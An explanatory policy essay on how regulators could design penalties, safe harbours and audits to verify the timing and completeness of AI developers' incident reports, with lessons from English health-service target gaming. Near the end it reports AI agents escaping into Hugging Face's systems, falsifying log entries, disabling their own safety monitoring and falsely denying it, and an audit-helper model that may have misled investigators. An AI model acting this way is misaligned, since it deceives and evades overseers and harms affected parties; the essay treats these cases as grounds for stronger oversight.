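Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the basic remedy in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Let *p* be the chance that the authority catches an offender who keeps quiet, and *F* the fine in that case. Someone who keeps quiet expects to pay *p* × *F* on average. The authority should therefore set the fine for owning up just below that amount:

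fine for reporting oneself < *p* × *F*

Offenders then come forward, and the law deters the offence almost as well because they expect to pay almost as much as before. The authority also saves the cost of investigating them. Offenders who dislike risk are better off too, since they face a certain small fine instead of a small chance of a large one.

Under New York's maximum of $1 million for a first violation, and with a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the fine for a voluntary late report would have to stay below $200,000. At $100,000 a day, the charge would reach that level after two days. A better design makes the penalty for concealment grow as well:

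daily charge for concealment > daily charge for lateness ÷ *p*

If *p* is 20 per cent, the daily penalty for concealment must be more than five times the daily penalty for late reporting. Reporting is then always cheaper than concealment, however late the report already is.

The model assumes that offenders know roughly how likely they are to be caught and that they can lose only the fine. A developer also risks lawsuits and bad publicity, so the discount may have to be larger. For near misses that nobody outside could discover, *p* is close to zero and no realistic fine would deter concealment, so it makes sense not to fine developers who report them voluntarily.

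### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects someone from a penalty if they meet its conditions. American aviation has a long-standing one for people who report their own mistakes, and TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* sets out its terms. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives the fine for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days. Crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders get no protection. Reports go to the space agency NASA instead of the FAA, and NASA removes the names and keeps no record of them.

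The ten-day limit would transfer to AI because it gives people a reason to report soon, and so would the exclusions, which keep the protection from covering the worst conduct. Anonymity would be hard to preserve, because only a handful of companies run frontier models and the details of a serious incident would usually identify the one responsible. Aviation also protects individual pilots and mechanics, who have licences to lose, while an AI rule would mostly protect companies. Protecting engineers who report might matter more, since they usually know about an incident first.

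GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports, alongside independent investigations of serious incidents. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), combines protection from liability with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. For a voluntary scheme, it suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith.

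The White House has moved in the same direction. On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued, its AI task force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, quotes an official as saying that the task force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months or longer, because the old standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. The official is anonymous and is the only source for this account. If the account is right, the task force reversed its position in about a month, since it had warned developers in October that reporting was "not optional". Even if federal agencies followed the advice,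 states could still sue.

The main objection is that protection can shield negligent companies. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls safe harbours from liability risky while nobody knows how large the dangers of AI are or which precautions work. It was criticising protection for companies that follow recommended practices, but the concern also applies to protection for self-reporting. Smalley reports California's allegation that OpenAI ignored obvious signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. If disclosing the attack had given OpenAI immunity for it, no court could test that allegation.

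A narrower safe harbour avoids most of this. The law could bar authorities and claimants from using the first notice as evidence of fault, while leaving them free to prove the same facts from logs, witnesses and the victim's own records. A company would lose little by writing a frank notice, and Hugging Face could still sue over activity recorded on its servers. Some developers would still worry that the notice could help investigators find evidence against them. That is a real disadvantage for them, but reports are partly meant to help authorities investigate.

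### A possible schedule

The charges below apply to late notices and reports about AI incidents. They scale with revenue so that they are significant for large developers as well as small ones. Their amounts are based on an assumed one-in-five chance that a concealed incident comes to light.

| What the developer did | Charge | Protection for the first notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a near miss late, on its own initiative | None, but it must explain the delay | Yes |
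| Reported a Tier 1 or 2 incident late, on its own initiative | 0.01% of annual revenue per day late | Yes |
| Knew of the incident and kept quiet until someone else revealed it | At least 0.05% of annual revenue per day late | No |
| Knowingly gave a false date or a false account | The concealment charge, plus a separate fine | No |

A developer with $500 million in revenue would owe $50,000 for each day a report was late, and one with $20 billion would owe $2 million. The concealment charge would take 60 days to reach 3 per cent of revenue, the EU's ceiling. Late containment needs a separate hourly charge, because an agent can do a lot of damage in less than a day.

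These rates are illustrative, and the least certain number behind them is the one-in-five chance of discovery. If the true chance is one in 20, the fine for concealment would have to be more than 20 times the fine for lateness, and a court might refuse to impose it. Audits that raised the chance from one in 20 to one in five would increase the expected fine for concealment as much as quadrupling the fine itself would.

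## Checking that reported times and counts are true

A developer writes its own incident reports, so it can appear to meet a deadline by changing a single date. Staff at English ambulance services similarly changed recorded times, and inspectors detected this using little more than a list of response times.

### The spike at eight minutes

The Commission for Health Improvement first found the "corrected" times at one service. It then reanalysed the data from every English service and found the practice at about a third of them, roughly ten. Bevan and Hamblin say the main cause was a culture in which staff felt pressure to record the "right" answer.

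True response times form a ragged curve that falls gradually, with no jump at eight minutes. At some services the curve had a small step at the eight-minute mark, at others a bulge, and at one a tall spike. Another service had innocent spikes at every whole minute because its staff entered many times by hand and rounded them. Similarly, an AI incident register full of times like 09:00 and 14:30 would suggest that someone had filled it in from memory, which is poor record-keeping but not fraud.

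The commission also ran a statistical test on the services with a clear jump. It fitted a line to the number of calls reached at each point between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes, then extended the line to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. If staff had moved late calls below the limit, the minute after it would contain fewer calls than predicted. At most of the services with a significant jump, the actual number fell outside the 95 per cent prediction range. The test probably exaggerated the shortfall, because the commission fitted the line to the same minute into which staff had moved the altered calls.

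The commission estimated that even the most dramatic corrections had improved a service's performance by at most 6 per cent, while reported performance had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Corrections therefore do not explain most of the improvement, but this test could not detect every kind of false time. An error that takes 30 seconds off every call, for example, shifts the whole curve and leaves no spike. The national audit of 2006 found inaccurate times at six of 31 services, some of which had started the clock late, while others had not synchronised the switchboard's clocks with the paramedics'.

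Exposure did not end the practice either. Control room staff at the Wiltshire service manually changed the times of nearly 600 Category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. The commission had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and the service's leadership had changed at least twice since.

### Calculating the excess

Bunching is easier to measure if the auditor fits the curve to cases well away from the limit, as Gruber and colleagues did for emergency departments:

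excess = cases observed near the limit − cases expected from a smooth curve

Suppose a regulator has 100 incident reports under a 72-hour rule. Nine arrived between hours 48 and 54, eight in the next six hours and seven in the six after that. If the trend had continued, six would have arrived in the last six hours before the limit, but 24 did, 18 more than expected. If the expected number really were six, the probability of 24 or more arriving by chance would be less than one in a million.

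The limit has clearly affected what developers recorded, but three behaviours could produce the same 18 reports. Engineers may have noticed the deadline at hour 60 and hurried. They may have finished at hour 20 and held the report back. Or they may have finished at hour 80 and entered a discovery time ten hours later than the true one. The first behaviour can do a lot of good, as it apparently did in emergency departments.

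An auditor has to open the files to tell these cases apart. Drafts dated between hours 60 and 70 suggest haste, and a finished draft from hour 20 suggests that someone held the report back. If a staff message discusses the incident before its official discovery time, that time may be false. The auditor should also check some reports from the middle of the range, because a developer that falsifies carefully will avoid times in the last six hours.

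The calculation is useless for a developer with five reports a year, because five are too few to fit a curve to. If the regulator used the 6 per cent rate from the example instead, an honest developer would still have at least one of its five reports in the last six hours in about 27 per cent of years, and two or more in about 3 per cent. Among 20 honest developers, there would be a 48 per cent chance each year that at least one had two or more. Combining all the developers' reports would show whether reports bunch across the industry, but not who is cheating. The method suits large sets of records, such as those of customer complaints or patch installations.

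Counts need checking as well as times. *Examining organisational responses to performance-based financial incentive systems* found a threshold effect in the share of NHS staff vaccinated against flu, which affected payments to hospitals. The study could not show that anyone had manipulated the data, but the rules made it possible. For example, a hospital could count student nurses among the vaccinated without counting them in the total. An AI developer could similarly raise its on-time reporting rate by leaving late incidents out of the total because they were "still under review".

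### Comparing records from different sources

A second record kept by someone else is a better check than the distribution of the reported figures. Bevan and Hood report that in 2004–05, English hospitals said 96 per cent of emergency patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients in a national survey said the same. Patients misremember, and some may have counted from a different moment, so the gap does not measure fraud, but it gives an auditor a reason to look at individual records.

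For an AI incident, several records may exist:

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System logs | When the model acted and when an alert fired | Staff or the model itself may have altered them |
| Internal messages and tickets | When staff first understood what had happened | Staff may have avoided writing things down |
| The affected party's records | When the model entered its system and when the developer's warning arrived | The affected party may want compensation |
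| Employee reports | What staff knew before the official discovery date | An employee may have seen only part of the case |
| An outside investigation | How the other records fit together | The developer may have limited access |
| The developer's published cases | Which incidents should also appear in confidential filings | The developer chooses what to publish |

The dates of the Hugging Face attack show why an auditor needs more than one of these. OpenAI says in its technical report that it detected suspicious activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face on 20 July, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July.

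OpenAI's internal alerts went back to 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the same hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the compromise of Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. A form that gave 19 July as the date of discovery would be accurate about the attack on Hugging Face but would omit the two earlier warnings. OpenAI disclosed these dates itself and concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

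Prosecutors can demand such records when a company does not volunteer them. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Subpoenas are useful once an incident is known, but they are a poor way to discover incidents.

### What outside investigators could check

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of the agents' conduct. The three investigators, working for METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it added a larger, overlapping set, for a total of about 1,300.

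The investigators then tested whether their set of transcripts was complete. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. From this they estimated that the agents in their data wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. An auditor could check an incident register the same way, by taking a random sample of outsiders' complaints and counting how many appear in the register.

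The investigators were not fully independent. OpenAI restricted the dates and topics they could study and could redact information that was not public. The investigators also say that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Because they did not have access to OpenAI's own investigation, the fullest independent account does not verify when the company's staff learned of each event. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outside experts to have broad access after serious incidents, including the ability to run the models and analyse training data.

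Employees can often report what an investigator cannot see, such as a manager's request to wait until Monday before calling something an incident. Whistle-blowers prompted the 2006 ambulance audit. Bevan and Hood note that at five of the nine English trusts that had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, the practice was discovered only after pressure from outsiders.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

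Published counts of AI incidents vary widely. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 misbehaviour cases by 16 October. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. METR has documented 44 incidents across the major developers, according to The Decoder. The definitions differ, so all three counts could be right. A regulator could still ask OpenAI to list the losses of control alleged in the lawsuit and mark which it had published.

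Two overlapping lists also allow a rough estimate of how many incidents appear on neither:

estimated total = developer's count × outsiders' count ÷ cases on both lists

Suppose a developer's register contains 20 incidents, outsiders know of 10, and five are on both lists. The register then contains half of the incidents that outsiders know about. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is 20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40. The two lists together contain 25 different incidents, so about 15 are missing from both. With only five shared incidents, the estimate is very rough. It is also probably too low, because conspicuous incidents tend to appear on both lists.

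Only someone who can see both lists can make this calculation. New York and California both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so neither a journalist nor a company whose server an agent has attacked can use a records request to find out when the developer says it discovered the attack. There are good reasons for the exemption, since a report may describe a flaw that hasn't been fixed, and developers may write more frankly in private. But it means that almost no one except the regulator could notice a false date.

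A narrower exemption would keep most of these benefits. After 90 days, the authority could publish one line per incident with its tier, the main dates and whether the developer had warned the people affected. Much sooner, it could send each affected party the relevant part of the timeline and ask whether it matches their records.

### The measurement week of March 2003

The government once chose a single week to measure how well emergency departments in England were meeting the four-hour target, and told hospitals in advance which week it would be. The goal at the time was to meet the target for 90 per cent of patients. The Independent's *Hospitals hit waiting target* reports a British Medical Association survey of 95 consultants. In the week before the measurement, 55 per cent of their departments met the target. That rose to 85 per cent during the measured week, which began on 24 March,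 and fell to 63 per cent the week after.

In a survey reported by HSJ (2003), 72 per cent of departments had made exceptional arrangements. Nearly 60 per cent used more agency staff, 23 per cent had staff work double or extended shifts, and 16 per cent cancelled planned operations. The survey may overstate the problem, because consultants who disliked the exercise had more reason to reply. *Hospitals take short term measures to meet targets* (Mayor, 2003) gives preliminary results from the first 100 replies to 500 questionnaires.

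*Effectiveness of measures to reduce emergency department waiting times*, a separate survey by Munro, Mason and Nicholl, had a better response, with replies from 111 of 198 departments. It found that 39 per cent had added hours for senior doctors, 32 per cent for junior doctors and 29 per cent for nurses. Another 32 per cent had changed nothing. Performance improved most in departments that took the most measures, whichever ones they chose.

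Liam Fox, speaking for the opposition in Parliament, called the exercise "a charade", and the minister David Lammy replied that "the milestone focuses minds" (Hansard (2003)). Both had a point. Most of the patients recorded as seen quickly that week really were, although a third of the consultants in the BMA survey doubted their own departments' published figures. But the week showed how hospitals could perform with extra staff rather than how they ordinarily performed. An AI developer that knew an auditor would examine its March incidents could likewise put its best engineers on call in March.

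### Checks without warning

In *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, Bevan and Hood (2004) argued for more randomness in how the government assessed hospitals. They compared this to an exam where students have to study the whole syllabus because they don't know the questions. English inspectors already had to visit care homes unannounced.

Regulators should also keep the exact test secret. Bevan and Hood (2006) discuss Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988. But they argue that if he had known the threshold that triggered an investigation, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. Similarly, a regulator that looks for reports filed in the last six hours before a deadline should not disclose the six-hour window.

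Visits also give staff a chance to talk to inspectors. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely left without a useful tip from an employee.

Unpredictable inspections have drawbacks. An announced date can make an organisation examine itself carefully beforehand, and Bevan and Hood warn that managers who cannot predict what inspectors will assess may become fatalistic and stop planning. Unpredictability may also be unfair. *What Might Be Required for Inspections to Be Considered Fair?* argues that organisations should know the standards in advance and that inspectors should treat similar cases alike, though it accepts that always using the same criteria invites gaming. Surprise visits may also damage trust, and a developer that has volunteered information may volunteer less after one.

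The authority can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the standards, the penalties and the method of random selection, and keeping only the audit dates and the chosen cases secret. Voluntary disclosure should not raise a developer's chance of selection. Suppose the authority audits each report with a probability of 25 per cent, and an audit detects a false date 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching one false report is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent, the figure assumed in the penalty schedule above. A developer that files four false reports has a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, chance of being caught at least once. Since serious incidents are rare, the authority could audit all reports in Tiers 1 and 2 and use random selection only for the rest.

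An audit of submitted reports cannot reveal an incident that nobody reported. Inspectors should therefore also choose some days at random, ask for the alerts from those days, and trace a few to see what staff did. They could also send a realistic complaint to the developer's reporting address and time the reply. A few senior people at the company would need to know about this test so that nobody shut down a working service because of it.

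### Protecting the evidence

None of these checks works if the evidence is gone. GovAI recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of attributing actions to a particular agent. Under the EU code of practice, a provider must keep its documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). That does not help if the developer deleted the raw logs before anyone noticed the incident. Anthropic took about four months to discover the first visa application its model had filed, so deleting logs after 90 days could have destroyed the evidence.

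Keeping all records for years would be expensive, and customers' conversations contain private information. A reasonable compromise is to keep records of agents' tool use and network connections for at least a year, keep full transcripts for a shorter time, and stop deleting either as soon as an alert or complaint suggests a serious incident.

The developer should also be unable to edit a timestamp unnoticed. One method uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file:

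today's code = hash(yesterday's code + today's log)

Each evening the developer sends an outside body a code computed from all the log entries so far. The outside body does not need to see the log itself. If someone later changes an entry from 3 March, the codes for that day and every later day will no longer match the log. A company that realises in June that it missed a deadline in March therefore cannot rewrite the entry without being detected. The codes do not prevent anyone from writing a false entry, leaving one out, or changing one before that evening's code is sent.

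Accurate clocks also matter. The transcripts from the Hugging Face attack had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct them. They checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

AI agents can falsify records themselves. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained entries that agents had falsified, although all of these cases were small experiments. The authoritative log should therefore be on a system that the agent cannot write to. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. Investigators can use an agent's account of its actions as a lead, but should never accept it as proof of what happened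 or when.

The same caution applies to AI systems that help with the audit. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Auditors will often need such help, but they should use a model that was not involved in the incident, and people should check a random sample of its findings against the original logs.

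### What each law allows

Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", and say the state will need to strengthen the system for evaluating developers. The American laws currently rely more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report.

| Law | Available checks | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Members of the public can report incidents; the law protects employees who work on serious safety risks and report a danger or a breach; the Attorney General can sue | No routine audit or inspection |
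| New York RAISE Act | The Department of Financial Services can compare filings; the Attorney General can sue over missing reports and false statements | No required independent audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | Audits begin only in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Authorities can demand documents and inspect without notice | The logging duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest |
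| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model with outside experts and fine a provider for misleading answers | No required outside investigation, and no express power in these provisions to inspect premises without notice |

Illinois's audits, which Morrison Foerster calls the first of their kind in a state law, could become the most useful American check. They will help with deadlines only if auditors test incident dates against logs and messages, because confirming that a company has an incident policy doesn't show whether a report was late. California could make a good deal of progress sooner by requiring the date of discovery on its form and giving the Office of Emergency Services the right to see the records behind that date.

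The choice of auditor matters too. Tenbensel and colleagues conclude that gaming of New Zealand's emergency target was inevitable because nobody independent monitored or verified the figures. England had plenty of inspectors but no systematic audit of the figures. Bevan and Hood suggest the cynical explanation that the government had little reason to look closely because it wanted to announce better figures. An AI authority that wants to show that its new deadline works will face the same temptation. It should publish the results of its audits, and a body that answers to the legislature should check a sample of those audits. If developers pay for their own audits, the authority should still choose which incidents the auditor examines.
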